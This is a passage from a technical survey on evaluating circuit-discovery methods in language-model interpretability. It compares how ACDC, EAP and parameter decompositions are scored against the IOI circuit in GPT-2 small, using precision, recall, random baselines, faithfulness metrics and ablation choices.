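| ACDC | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| HISP | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Each of the three methods comes first in at least one column. All the columns use the same task, model and published circuit, and differ only in what the search tracked and what the researchers counted.

This matters for later papers that reuse these baselines. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, reported larger areas for their method than for all three baselines on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, except on Docstring edges, where ACDC did better. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. O'Neill and Bui trained one on head outputs from five IOI prompts and five prompts with a third name. They labelled each head's output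 with its strongest feature and scored the head by how many of these labels appeared only on the IOI prompts.

The method has the advantage of running in seconds without an output metric. But the bar for each competing method shows its area averaged over KL divergence and the task's own metric. With the figures above, ACDC's average for IOI edges would be 0.73, although anyone using ACDC on IOI could choose KL divergence and get 0.87.

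### The same picks against 26 heads

Seth and colleagues' appendix describes their key as name movers, backup name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads, duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads. It leaves out the negative name movers. The published circuit has 24 heads in those six classes, so the 15-head key also omits nine of them. Rescoring EAP's picks against all 26 heads takes three assumptions:

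- All 15 heads in the shorter key belong to the published 26.
- The first MLP counts as a wrong pick, because the published list contains only heads.
- Between none and all of the five other heads are among the 11 heads that the shorter key omits.

| Key | Other picks that count as correct | Hits | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 heads | 0 | 9 | 60% | 60% | 0.43 |
| 26 heads | 0 | 9 | 60% | 35% | 0.28 |
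| 26 heads | 2 | 11 | 73% | 42% | 0.37 |
| 26 heads | 5 | 14 | 93% | 54% | 0.52 |

Recall falls in every case, and precision stays the same or rises. With 15 picks, recall cannot exceed 15/26, or 58%, even if every pick is correct.

ACDC's result shows that the shorter key omits at least four of the six layer 10 heads in the published circuit. ACDC picked 15 heads, including all 12 in layer 10, and only two of the 15 were in the key. EAP also picked mostly from the middle and late layers, so some of its five picks counted as wrong are probably in the published circuit.

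ACDC's score changes even more. When scored against the 26 heads, it has at least six correct heads, which raises its precision from 13% to at least 40%.

Other papers use different versions of the answer key. Haklay and colleagues use 18 heads in six classes, which matches the published list without its eight backup heads. Their key appears to keep the negative heads that the other shortened key drops, so a method good at finding negative heads would score better on theirs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes a circuit of roughly 15 heads and uses ten of them.

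None of these choices is clearly wrong. Mechanistic Validity, a website that checks circuit claims against a list of criteria, points out in its *Case Study* of the IOI circuit that the model does not need the backup heads while the main name movers are working. Whether the backup heads belong to the circuit depends on what "minimal" means.

### Fifteen random heads

Scores need a chance level for comparison. Drawing *n* heads at random from 144, with *K* of them in the key, gives on average *n* × *K*/144 hits. For 15 picks, that is:

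- 1.6 hits against the 15-head key, for a precision of 10%
- 2.7 hits against the 26-head key, for a precision of 18%

EAP found nine of the 15 key heads, far above both. The chance of drawing nine or more of them at random is about one in three million.

Random heads are a weak baseline, though. Thirteen of the 36 heads in the last three layers belong to the published circuit, so drawing 15 heads at random from those layers would give 5.4 hits on average. This requires knowing only that the heads that write the answer must be near the output. Picking all 12 heads in layer 10 gives six hits, a precision of 50%, without running any discovery method. ACDC's rescored precision of 40% is much less impressive by comparison.

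A better baseline would draw the same number of heads from each layer as the method did. If EAP chose two heads from layer 7 and five from layer 9, each random set should too. Any remaining advantage would come from choosing the right heads within a layer.

Seth and colleagues do compare circuits with random ones of the same size, and with ones chosen by the size of their weights, but they use these baselines for behaviour and not for overlap with the key. Their formula would work for overlap as well:

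z = (the method's score − the average random score) / (standard deviation of the random scores)

For EAP against the 15-head key this is (9 − 1.6)/1.1, or about 6.6.

### Heads, edges and positions

The chance level also depends on what is counted. Wang and colleagues counted pairs of head and token position, because most heads in their circuit matter only at particular words.

| Unit | Share that is in the IOI key | Accuracy of an empty circuit |
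|---|---|---|
| Head | 18% | 82% |
| Edge | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Head at one token position | 1.1% | 98.9% |

A precision of 20% is therefore close to chance for heads but about six times better than chance for edges.

Converting one unit to another can also put a method at a disadvantage. HISP and Subnetwork Probing choose whole components, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the chosen components as chosen too. Two heads in different layers are connected by three edges, one into each of the later head's queries, keys and values. One wrong head among 15 can therefore add up to 42 wrong edges, while ACDC can keep the same head with a single edge. Conmy and colleagues included component scores to be fairer to the other two methods, but on IOI with KL divergence, HISP's area fell from 0.79 for edges to 0.67 for components.

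An "edge-level" score can measure how well a method identifies heads rather than edges. O'Neill and Bui's edge-level method starts with pairs of heads whose features tend to occur together on IOI prompts. It then counts how often each head appears among the top pairs and uses the total to decide whether that head is in the circuit. Its area under the curve is therefore not directly comparable with ACDC's edge-level area, which measures how well ACDC identifies edges.

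Edges give more information than heads about how a circuit works, but the IOI edge key is less reliable than the list of heads because Conmy and colleagues filled in many of its connections by rule. For IOI, it is safer to base the main score on heads and use the few connections that Wang and colleagues tested directly as a separate check.

### Matching the size of the answer

ACDC's main IOI run in 2023 picked nine heads, all correct, which gives it 100% precision and 35% recall. EAP picked 15 heads and also has 35% recall if none of the five uncertain heads counts as correct. In that case the two methods tie on recall, even though EAP picked six more heads.

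The simplest remedy is to have each method rank all the heads and to score the rankings at the same cut-offs. With a 26-head key, the natural cut-offs might be 10, 15 and 26. At 26, precision and recall are equal because the method's answer and the key contain the same number of heads. This is harder with methods that return a set instead of a ranking. As ACDC's 15 picks show, converting a set into a ranking can produce a score that mostly reflects the conversion. It would be better to run ACDC at thresholds that return roughly the required number of heads and report the exact number each time.

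Researchers sometimes combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 0.60 for EAP against the 15-head key and 0.54 in the middle case against the 26-head key. Finding the cut-off with the best F1 requires the answer key, so choosing it on the test task gives too optimistic a score. O'Neill and Bui found that nearly the same cut-off was best for IOI and Greater-Than. If that holds more widely, researchers could set the cut-off on a task with a known circuit and use it on a task without one.

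Rank-one pieces need a different way of matching size. One head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights in its four matrices, and a rank-one piece takes 1,536 numbers, so a head is as large as 128 pieces and 15 heads are as large as 1,920. Allowing each method 15 "components" would give the decomposition less than 1% as many parameters as the 15 heads. Bushnaq and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared subcomponents with transcoders, and they reported results under three ways of counting. A comparison with targeted discovery should also report results under more than one.

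### Recall by class and by causal effect

Counting heads gives the eight backup heads more than twice as much weight as the three main name movers. Counting by class avoids this. Here are two invented sets of nine correct heads:

| Heads found | Recall by head | Classes with at least one head found | Average recall within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers, 4 S-inhibition, 2 previous-token | 35% | 3 of 7 | 43% |
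| 1 name mover, 8 backup name movers | 35% | 2 of 7 | 19% |

The first set covers three different steps of the computation, while the second consists almost entirely of substitutes for a single step. The average within classes distinguishes the two sets best.

Counting a class as found when only one of its heads appears is much more lenient. On Greater-Than, ACDC's recall was 26% by edge but 100% by class. Chance scores are also high under this rule, since nine random heads cover 1.5 of the seven IOI classes on average, and 15 cover 2.3. ACDC's nine heads covered three classes, only twice the chance average, although all nine were correct, which is very unlikely to be luck. Conmy and colleagues include the previous-token heads among the three classes in one passage but list them as missing in another.

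A decomposition may produce groups of components without naming what each group does. Such groups could still be scored the way Haklay and colleagues do it. They pair the discovered groups one to one with the published classes, choosing the pairing that puts the most components in the right class, and report the share of components classed correctly. This measures whether the method grouped the right components together.

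Recall can instead give each head a weight according to its causal effect:

weighted recall = total effect of the key heads found / total effect of all the key heads

If an answer key contains heads A, B, C and D, with invented effects of 1.5, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, a method that finds only A and B has a recall of 50% by count but 83% by effect. Weighting by effect seems sensible, since missing D hardly matters. The weights should be the absolute values of the effects, because otherwise the negative name movers would subtract from the total.

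Effects are hard to assign to one head at a time. In its tests at the final token of the IOI prompt, *Same behavior, different mechanism* found no single head of GPT-2 small that scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads together scored above 0.9. Their separate effects sum to at most 0.22, so most of their effect appears only when they act together. Redundancy between heads also makes it hard to assign effects to them individually.

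Weights from patching also favour methods that rank heads by patching. In an extreme example from *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, one measure ranks ten IOI heads exactly as activation patching does, with a correlation of 1.000 for every set of prompts. The paper explains that this is an algebraic identity, because the measure is defined as the effect of patching a single head. Such a score cannot count as evidence for a method. Weighted recall is still useful as a second figure alongside the plain count, especially if the weights come from ablating groups of heads.

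### Assigning subcomponents to heads

These scores can be applied to a decomposition only after its pieces have been translated into heads. In GPT-2 small, the output of a query matrix is a vector of 768 numbers, and each of the 12 heads uses its own block of 64. A rank-one piece of that matrix writes along a direction *u*, which can have nonzero numbers in all 12 blocks. The same is true for key and value matrices. In the output matrix, the direction *v* that the piece reads divides into blocks instead. Cao and colleagues use this division to examine a piece one head at a time.

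One way to assign a piece is by weight norm, the squared length of each block as a share of the whole:

share of head *h* = |*u*ₕ|² / |*u*|²

The piece is then assigned to the head with the largest share. This takes little compute and needs no prompts, but the shares depend partly on arbitrary scales. Multiplying a head's query weights by ten and dividing its key weights by ten would not change what the head does, because attention depends only on the product of the two, but it would raise the head's share of every query piece.

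The alternative is to assign the piece to the head whose block has the largest ablation effect, measured by setting that block alone to zero, rerunning the prompt and recording how much the logit difference changes. In Cao and colleagues' decomposition, about 32 pieces per matrix are active at a typical token. With 48 attention matrices and 12 blocks per piece, this method takes roughly 18,000 runs per token, which is feasible. But like patching, it can undervalue redundant heads.

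The two rules can disagree about the same output. Suppose a decomposition selects five pieces for IOI, each divided between two heads. All the numbers here are invented, but the circuit heads are real ones from the published list:

| Piece | Circuit head (share of norm, effect) | Other head (share of norm, effect) | Assigned by norm | Assigned by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 (70%, 0.30) | 9.2 (30%, 0.02) | 9.9, correct | 9.9, correct |
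| 2 | 8.6 (40%, 0.25) | 8.1 (60%, 0.01) | 8.1, wrong | 8.6, correct |
| 3 | 7.9 (45%, 0.12) | 7.2 (55%, 0.03) | 7.2, wrong | 7.9, correct |
| 4 | 10.0 (80%, 0.15) | 10.3 (20%, 0.01) | 10.0, correct | 10.0, correct |
| 5 | 6.9 (65%, 0.02) | 6.4 (35%, 0.06) | 6.9, correct | 6.4, wrong |

Precision is 60% by norm and 80% by effect. A third rule might assign a piece to every head that holds at least 30% of the piece's norm. That would return nine heads, five of them in the circuit. Compared with the first rule, precision would fall from 60% to 56%, but the number of circuit heads found would rise from three to five.

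The effect rule seems better for a comparison on IOI, because the task is about which parts change the answer. It would also make sense to add up the effects of all selected pieces within each head and rank the heads by the total. The decomposition would then be scored on 15 heads, like EAP, and ten small pieces of the same head would count as one find. However, this would discard the extra detail that a decomposition is supposed to provide.

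Scoring VPD also requires combining the causal importances from different tokens and prompts into one task score for each piece. Averaging them would favour pieces that matter a little everywhere, while taking the maximum would favour pieces that matter once. Many pieces also have an importance of exactly zero, so the importances can't be used to rank them against each other. If a needed piece is among them, no threshold on the ROC curve would include it without including all the others.

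Cao and colleagues' IOI results cannot show which rule works best. They started from the published heads, so counting those heads would give perfect precision regardless of what the decomposition found elsewhere. One of their pieces in induction head 5.5 responds to any token after a name, although the task needs only the token after "John". That piece would count as fully correct if the key listed heads, but might not if it listed functions.

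### Correct finds that the key omits

When a method finds a real part of the circuit that is missing from the answer key, that part counts as a false positive. Head 1.0 on the Docstring task is a likely example, since including it lowered ACDC's precision against the first hand-traced list.

An incomplete answer key can reverse a comparison between the two methods, especially if one of them resembles the procedure that produced the key. Search engine evaluators have long had a similar problem, because nobody can read the whole web to find every relevant page. They pool the top results from all the engines under test and have people judge those. Researchers could do the same with circuits by pooling the heads that either method finds outside the key and testing each one by intervention.

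Here is how that might change EAP's score. EAP's nine hits and five extra heads are real, while everything about the rival decomposition is invented. It also submits 15 heads, of which eight are in the 15-head key and seven are extras. Three of the extras are the same as EAP's, so the pool contains 5 + 7 − 3 = 9 heads. Suppose five of them pass the test, including two that both methods found and three that only the decomposition found. The corrected key now has 20 heads:

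| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9/15 = 60% | 11/15 = 73% | 9/15 = 60% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Decomposition (invented) | 8/15 = 53% | 13/15 = 87% | 8/15 = 53% | 13/20 = 65% |

The decomposition goes from slightly behind to clearly ahead on both measures.

The test must do more than repeat one of the methods. If the judges patch one head at a time, they will reject any head whose function another head can take over. It would be fairer to test each extra head three ways: alone, with the main name movers already ablated, and together with other heads in the pool. The judges should also apply these tests to the original key, because some of its entries are weak.

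The size of the effect a head must have to count also matters. Almost any head has some effect on the output, so a low threshold would include much of the model. Shi and colleagues' minimality test, which compares edges against random ones, is a good standard and would work for heads too.

Pooling still misses heads that neither method found. In this example, 120 heads are in neither the original key nor the pool. The judges could test a random 20 of them. If one passed, that would suggest about six missing heads among the 120, though with so small a sample the true number could easily be as low as two or as high as 20.

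### What a blind comparison would fix in advance

Most of the choices above can move a score by ten percentage points or more, so researchers who make them after seeing the results can unintentionally favour either approach. Two recent papers on IOI fix choices beforehand, though neither compares discovery methods. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* preregistered ten heads, chosen to cover five roles, then checked the results with one head left out or replaced by another with the same role. The ranking of the roles hardly changed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests a new measure on the published IOI heads because other researchers had already settled their roles.

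GPT-2 small is a poor choice for a blind test, because a language model or a human labelling the pieces may already know its IOI circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also studies five models from Stanford's Mistral project that have the same architecture as GPT-2 small but started training from different random seeds. There is no reason to expect head 9.9 in one of these models to do what head 9.9 does in GPT-2 small, so the published list would not reveal the answer. A separate team could trace the circuit in one of them and withhold it from the labellers.

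The two sides and the judges would then need to agree on the following:

- The researchers running the decomposition finish training it before anyone tells them the task.
- Both sides get the same prompts for discovery, and the judges keep other prompts for the tests. The judges also choose the corrupted prompts.
- Both sides submit a ranking of all 144 heads. The rule for turning pieces into heads is public beforehand, and so is the treatment of MLPs.
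- The main score is precision and recall at two or three fixed sizes, with recall by class as a secondary score.
- The random baseline draws the same number of heads from each layer as the method did.
- The judges test the pooled extras without knowing which method proposed them, with the tests and pass marks written down in advance.

Researchers comparing the two methods should run each with several random seeds, because EAP-IG's circuits and VPD's subcomponents both vary from run to run. Testing on compiled or specially trained models as well would add an answer key that does not depend on patching experiments.

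Nobody appears to have scored whole-network decomposition and targeted circuit discovery against the same known circuits. Seth and colleagues compared targeted algorithms with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders, on a model with no independently traced circuits. Cao and colleagues compared several decompositions by how interpretable and editable their pieces were, and used IOI only as a case study. O'Neill and Bui come closest, since they scored learned features and ACDC against the same published circuits, but they trained their autoencoder on examples of the task, so their method is targeted too.

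## Scoring a circuit by the behaviour it preserves

Most tasks have no known circuit to compare against, so researchers score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. These scores separate good circuits from very bad ones, but they often rank two decent circuits of the same size in the wrong order. They also depend heavily on what replaces the ablated parts.

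### Two versions of faithfulness

One version of faithfulness compares predictions over the whole vocabulary. Geng and colleagues define it as:

faithfulness = −(average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's)

A perfect circuit scores 0, and worse circuits have negative scores.

The other version uses only the logits of the two candidate answers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, defines it as:

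faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is an average logit difference, and the empty circuit has every component ablated. Suppose the full model's logit difference on IOI is 3.5 and the empty circuit's is −3.5, because the corrupted prompts swap the names. A circuit that reaches 2.1 has a faithfulness of 5.6/7, or 0.8. A circuit that reaches 4.9 scores 1.2, because its logit difference in favour of the right name is larger than the full model's. This can happen when the circuit leaves out the negative name movers.

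KL divergence counts such overshoot as a mismatch. It also compares the predictions prompt by prompt, whereas an average logit difference can hide errors that cancel. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 7 on one and −1 on the other, both averages are 3, even though the circuit gets the second prompt wrong.

Neither version has a natural passing threshold. Shi and colleagues' 2024 comparison with random circuits provides one, but it is easy to meet because deleting even a tenth of a model at random is likely to remove something the task needs. The IOI circuit met it and still failed their stricter tests.

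### The benchmark's two areas

Faithfulness also depends on how large the circuit is. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method rank the model's edges, build circuits of ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot faithfulness *f* against size *k*. Two areas summarise the curve:

- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*, the area under the curve, where higher is better
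- integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best

CPR is for finding components that help with the task, while CMD is for finding all components that affect it, including those that hurt performance. If a curve stays at 0.5 for half the circuit sizes and at 1.5 for the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but its CMD is 0.5.

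The table gives scores for IOI, all in GPT-2 small except for the last column. Most of the scores come from a 2025 competition on the benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for recovering the edges of a known IOI circuit in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain it.

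| Ranking method | CMD | CPR | AUC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP, corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | – |

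The hybrid ensemble averages three kinds of EAP score with a learned edge mask. Circuits built from whole components score badly partly because the benchmark measures size in edges, and keeping a head adds all its outgoing edges to the count.

Exact edge patching ties for the best CMD on GPT-2 small but does worse than random on the known circuit. EAP with mean ablation has a CMD about ten times that of ordinary EAP, yet it recovers the known edges slightly better. These results give little reason to assume that CMD tracks recovery. They don't prove that it fails to, since the two models differ and Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

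A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' faithfulness, averaged over all sizes, is more than twice the full model's, which is strange for a score meant to show that a circuit preserves behaviour. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, report a CPR of only 0.97 for EAP-IG on the same task and model, with the same CMD of 0.03 as in the table. Their two figures add up to 1, as happens when the faithfulness curve never rises above 1. They probably ranked edges by absolute score, which adds harmful edges early, instead of adding the helpful ones first.

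For CMD, the benchmark ranks components by absolute score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that this penalises a method for correctly identifying a harmful component, because the method must then include that component early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD.

The leading method has changed since the competition. By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) had an average CPR of 5.6 across the benchmark's models and tasks, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which learns a single ranking of components by training masks of many sizes at once. A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared MAttr's released circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, which searches for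 sets of components whose joint removal does the most damage. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its average CMD works out at 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. By CMD, MAttr looks worse than the random edge rankings that Mueller and colleagues tested, which scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

Both areas also give most of their weight to circuits that are too large to explain much. The edge version of the published IOI circuit has about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges, but half of each area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25 just because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 over that range.

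To correct this, both 2026 papers put size on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cap faithfulness at 1. In their example from another model, one method's circuits work from the smallest sizes onward, while another's fail until they reach about 1% of the model and then exceed a faithfulness of 1. The second method does better on both CPR and CMD, but the first does better on the capped logarithmic score, by 0.76 to 0.59.

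### Removing the circuit instead of keeping it

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is enough for the task. To measure whether the model needs it, Vaidyanathan and colleagues leave the rest of the model running and patch the circuit itself:

kill = (full model − model with the circuit patched) / (full model − model with everything patched)

A second score, net, is the kill score minus the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. The subtraction matters because removing a component that every task uses would also give a high kill score. On Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but their net score was negative on three, meaning that removing them hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the task they were supposed to explain.

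Redundancy also makes these scores less reliable. In GPT-2 small, patching the main name movers as a group has an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held samples of the downstream components at their original values to stop those components from compensating. The order reversed, with an effect of 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

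### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation

To compute any of these scores, the researcher has to choose what replaces the ablated activations. The replacements can be zeros, averages or activations from another prompt (resampling). Optimal ablation, a method by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, instead learns constants that disturb the model's output as little as possible.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same IOI circuits under three of these. The table gives faithfulness by logit difference:

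| Circuit | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Learned edge mask, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The learned mask's score is furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest under resampling. The published circuit looks nearly complete under mean ablation, which is how Wang and colleagues tested it, but loses more than a third of the behaviour under resampling.

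A circuit also tends to score better when it is tested with the same ablation used to find it. That explains most of the gap between the three EAP rows in the benchmark table, since Mueller and colleagues tested all of them with activations from corrupted prompts. They also note that if the corrupted prompt replaces one name with a random third name, a circuit only has to favour the right name over a random one.

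### Equally sized circuits in the wrong order

Geng and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. They replaced some of the edges in a reference circuit with the same number from outside it, so every edited circuit had the same size. They made 30 random versions for each edit size, from a single edge to 75% of the circuit, which gave 180 edited circuits for IOI (963 edges each) and 180 for Greater-Than (235 edges each).

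They then measured two things for every circuit:

- **Faithfulness**, by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, under resampled, mean and zero ablation.
- **Held-out behaviour, *Q***, on 100 other prompts. For IOI, this is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when the model is wrong. For Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit picks a later year.

They always measured *Q* under resampling, using activations from three other prompts for each test prompt. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness has the lower *Q*.

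*Q* falls as more of a circuit's edges are replaced. The reference IOI circuit scores 99%, and the edited circuits average 95% with a twentieth of the edges replaced, 66% with a fifth replaced and 48% with three quarters replaced.

The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked. The number in brackets is the average loss in *Q*, in percentage points, from following the faithfulness ranking in those pairs.

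| Pairs | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, reference and edited | 4.4% (0.3) | 33.9% (6.6) | 3.9% (1.5) |
| IOI, two edited | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than, reference and edited | 1.7% (0.3) | 1.7% (0.3) | 55.6% (26.2) |
| Greater-Than, two edited | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |

The worst results are for Greater-Than under zero ablation, where they are about as good as chance. Of the 30 circuits with half their edges replaced, 26 scored above the reference, even though the 30 gave a valid year only 56% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for the reference. On IOI, mean ablation was the worst choice for comparisons with the reference, so the poor results can't be attributed to a single type of ablation.

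The resampling results are much less worrying. *Q* is based on 300 answers per circuit, so one answer is worth 0.33 points. In the first row, the average loss under resampling is 0.33 points, so every misranked pair differed by a single answer, which noise could easily explain. Across all four tasks in pretrained models, half of the misranked pairs of edited circuits under resampling lost one point or less, and about one in nine lost five points or more. Under zero ablation, about two thirds lost at least five points.

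*Q* also uses resampling, so comparing the three ablations against it favours resampling. A circuit that performs well with activations from other prompts will tend to have both a high *Q* and high faithfulness under resampling. Some of the extra misranking under mean and zero ablation may reflect the difference between those ablations and the resampling used in *Q*. The results show that the ranking depends on the ablation, but not that resampling gives the right ranking.

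Circuits found by real discovery methods are harder to tell apart than circuits made by random edits. Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times each on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an acronym-completion task. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs from a learned edge mask, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points. With mean ablation, the rate for EAP-IG rose to 46.2%, again close to chance. Using logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence gave similar rates overall, so changing the formula doesn't solve the problem.

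### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute this problem to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still compute during the test, but some of their inputs are replaced with averages, zeros or values from another prompt. A circuit can therefore score well because its components happen to keep working with those unusual inputs.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs whose *Q* differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored selected ablated connections to their values in the intact model on the same prompt, left the circuits unchanged, and compared faithfulness again. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some restoration put the two circuits in the right order on both the validation and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The typical fix at that level restored 17 connections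 into a single component.

This is good evidence that the replaced inputs contribute to misranking. The figure of 96 overstates how easily the misranking could be fixed, because the researchers had up to 50 attempts at each pair and already knew which circuit should rank higher. It would also help to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking. Restoration can't serve as a new score, because the restored signals may carry information the circuit could not have computed.

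### The model's own mistakes

A circuit that explains a model should also reproduce its mistakes, but GPT-2 small rarely makes any on IOI. Zhang and colleagues found 884 in 100,000 prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time. At that rate, a test on 100 prompts, like the one used for *Q*, would include about one mistake.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the four IOI circuits in the ablation table matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. The published circuit matched 15.2% of the wrong answers. Random guessing between the two names would match half. When the model is wrong, the published circuit therefore gives the correct name much more often than it repeats the model's mistake.

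The mistakes tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could flip, but the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared them with right answers that were equally close. Giving mistakes half the total weight when running ACDC didn't help much. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding missing heads worked better. Zhang and colleagues started with the published circuit and searched for heads at particular token positions that would bring back the mistakes. They added 63 of these head-position pairs and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong:

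| Circuit | Agreement on mistakes | Agreement on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Published, with its output shifted towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| Published, plus 63 selected head-position pairs | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Adding similar sets of pairs at random gave a median of 29.3% on the mistakes, so the improvement isn't just a matter of size.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the published one had missed. Some of them can be traced to the object in the sentence, such as the "bone" in "gave a bone to". The object affects which name the model picks, although it has no role in the three-step account of IOI. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with that for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. For 68 of these, the switch disappeared if they held the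 S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, so the object acts partly through those heads.

Some of the mistakes also depend on first-layer heads that process the correct name when it first appears. Three of these heads, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, are not among the 26 heads in the published circuit, so a discovery method that returned them would score lower on precision.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can share few edges and still both be good accounts of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for one task, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and repeated each extraction three times in each of five models.

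Rare and common tokens gave circuits with different edges, but this may not mean that the model handles them differently. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and edges found only with common tokens helped on rare ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different edges. When several routes can carry the same signal, small differences in the prompts can determine which ones ACDC keeps.

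Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow a different rule after each of two cues, and in these models the circuits differed in function as well as in edges.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 small. The EAP-IG circuits that Geng and colleagues found for Greater-Than gave a valid year 99.7% of the time, as often as the published circuit of the same size. Low overlap with a reference circuit is therefore weak evidence against a discovered circuit. A better test is to run each circuit on the prompts that produced the other. Researchers can also repeat the discovery and keep only the edges that appear in most runs.

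A circuit's score also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them, so a circuit with the wrong connections can score almost perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### What these scores can replace

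Behavioural scores are most useful for rejecting bad circuits on tasks where the correct circuit is unknown. They would also make it easier to compare targeted discovery with a decomposition, because researchers would not have to decide which head a rank-one piece belongs to. They would keep the selected pieces, remove the others and compare the output with the full model's. The benchmark's size rule might extend to such pieces, because it counts one dimension of a component's output as a fraction of that component's edges, and a rank-one piece also writes in a single direction.

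Both approaches would have to use the same ablation, though. Deleting a piece from the weights sets its contribution to zero, while most targeted methods substitute activations from a corrupted prompt. Because zero ablation can badly distort how circuits rank, a fair test would give each removed piece the value it has on the corrupted prompt, or run both approaches under several ablations.

Faithfulness can't replace precision, because adding an irrelevant head usually makes a circuit larger without changing its score. It can't replace recall either, since the published IOI circuit scores 0.956 while leaving out heads that determine some of the model's answers. If two circuits of the same size have scores only a few points apart, it makes more sense to treat them as tied and test them on prompts where their answers differ, including prompts the model gets wrong.

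## Which components each approach misses

A method can miss a component because it estimates the component's importance badly, as gradient methods do with head 4.11 on IOI. It can also miss one because of how it defines importance, and a better search doesn't fix that. Activation patching, pruning and parameter decomposition define importance differently, so they can disagree about which components matter.

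### Redundancy, cancellation and conjunction

Suppose that only components A and B affect the logit difference on some prompt. They might be redundant (either is enough), cancel each other out, or work only in conjunction (the task needs both). Here are invented logit differences for each case:

| Case | Both on | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
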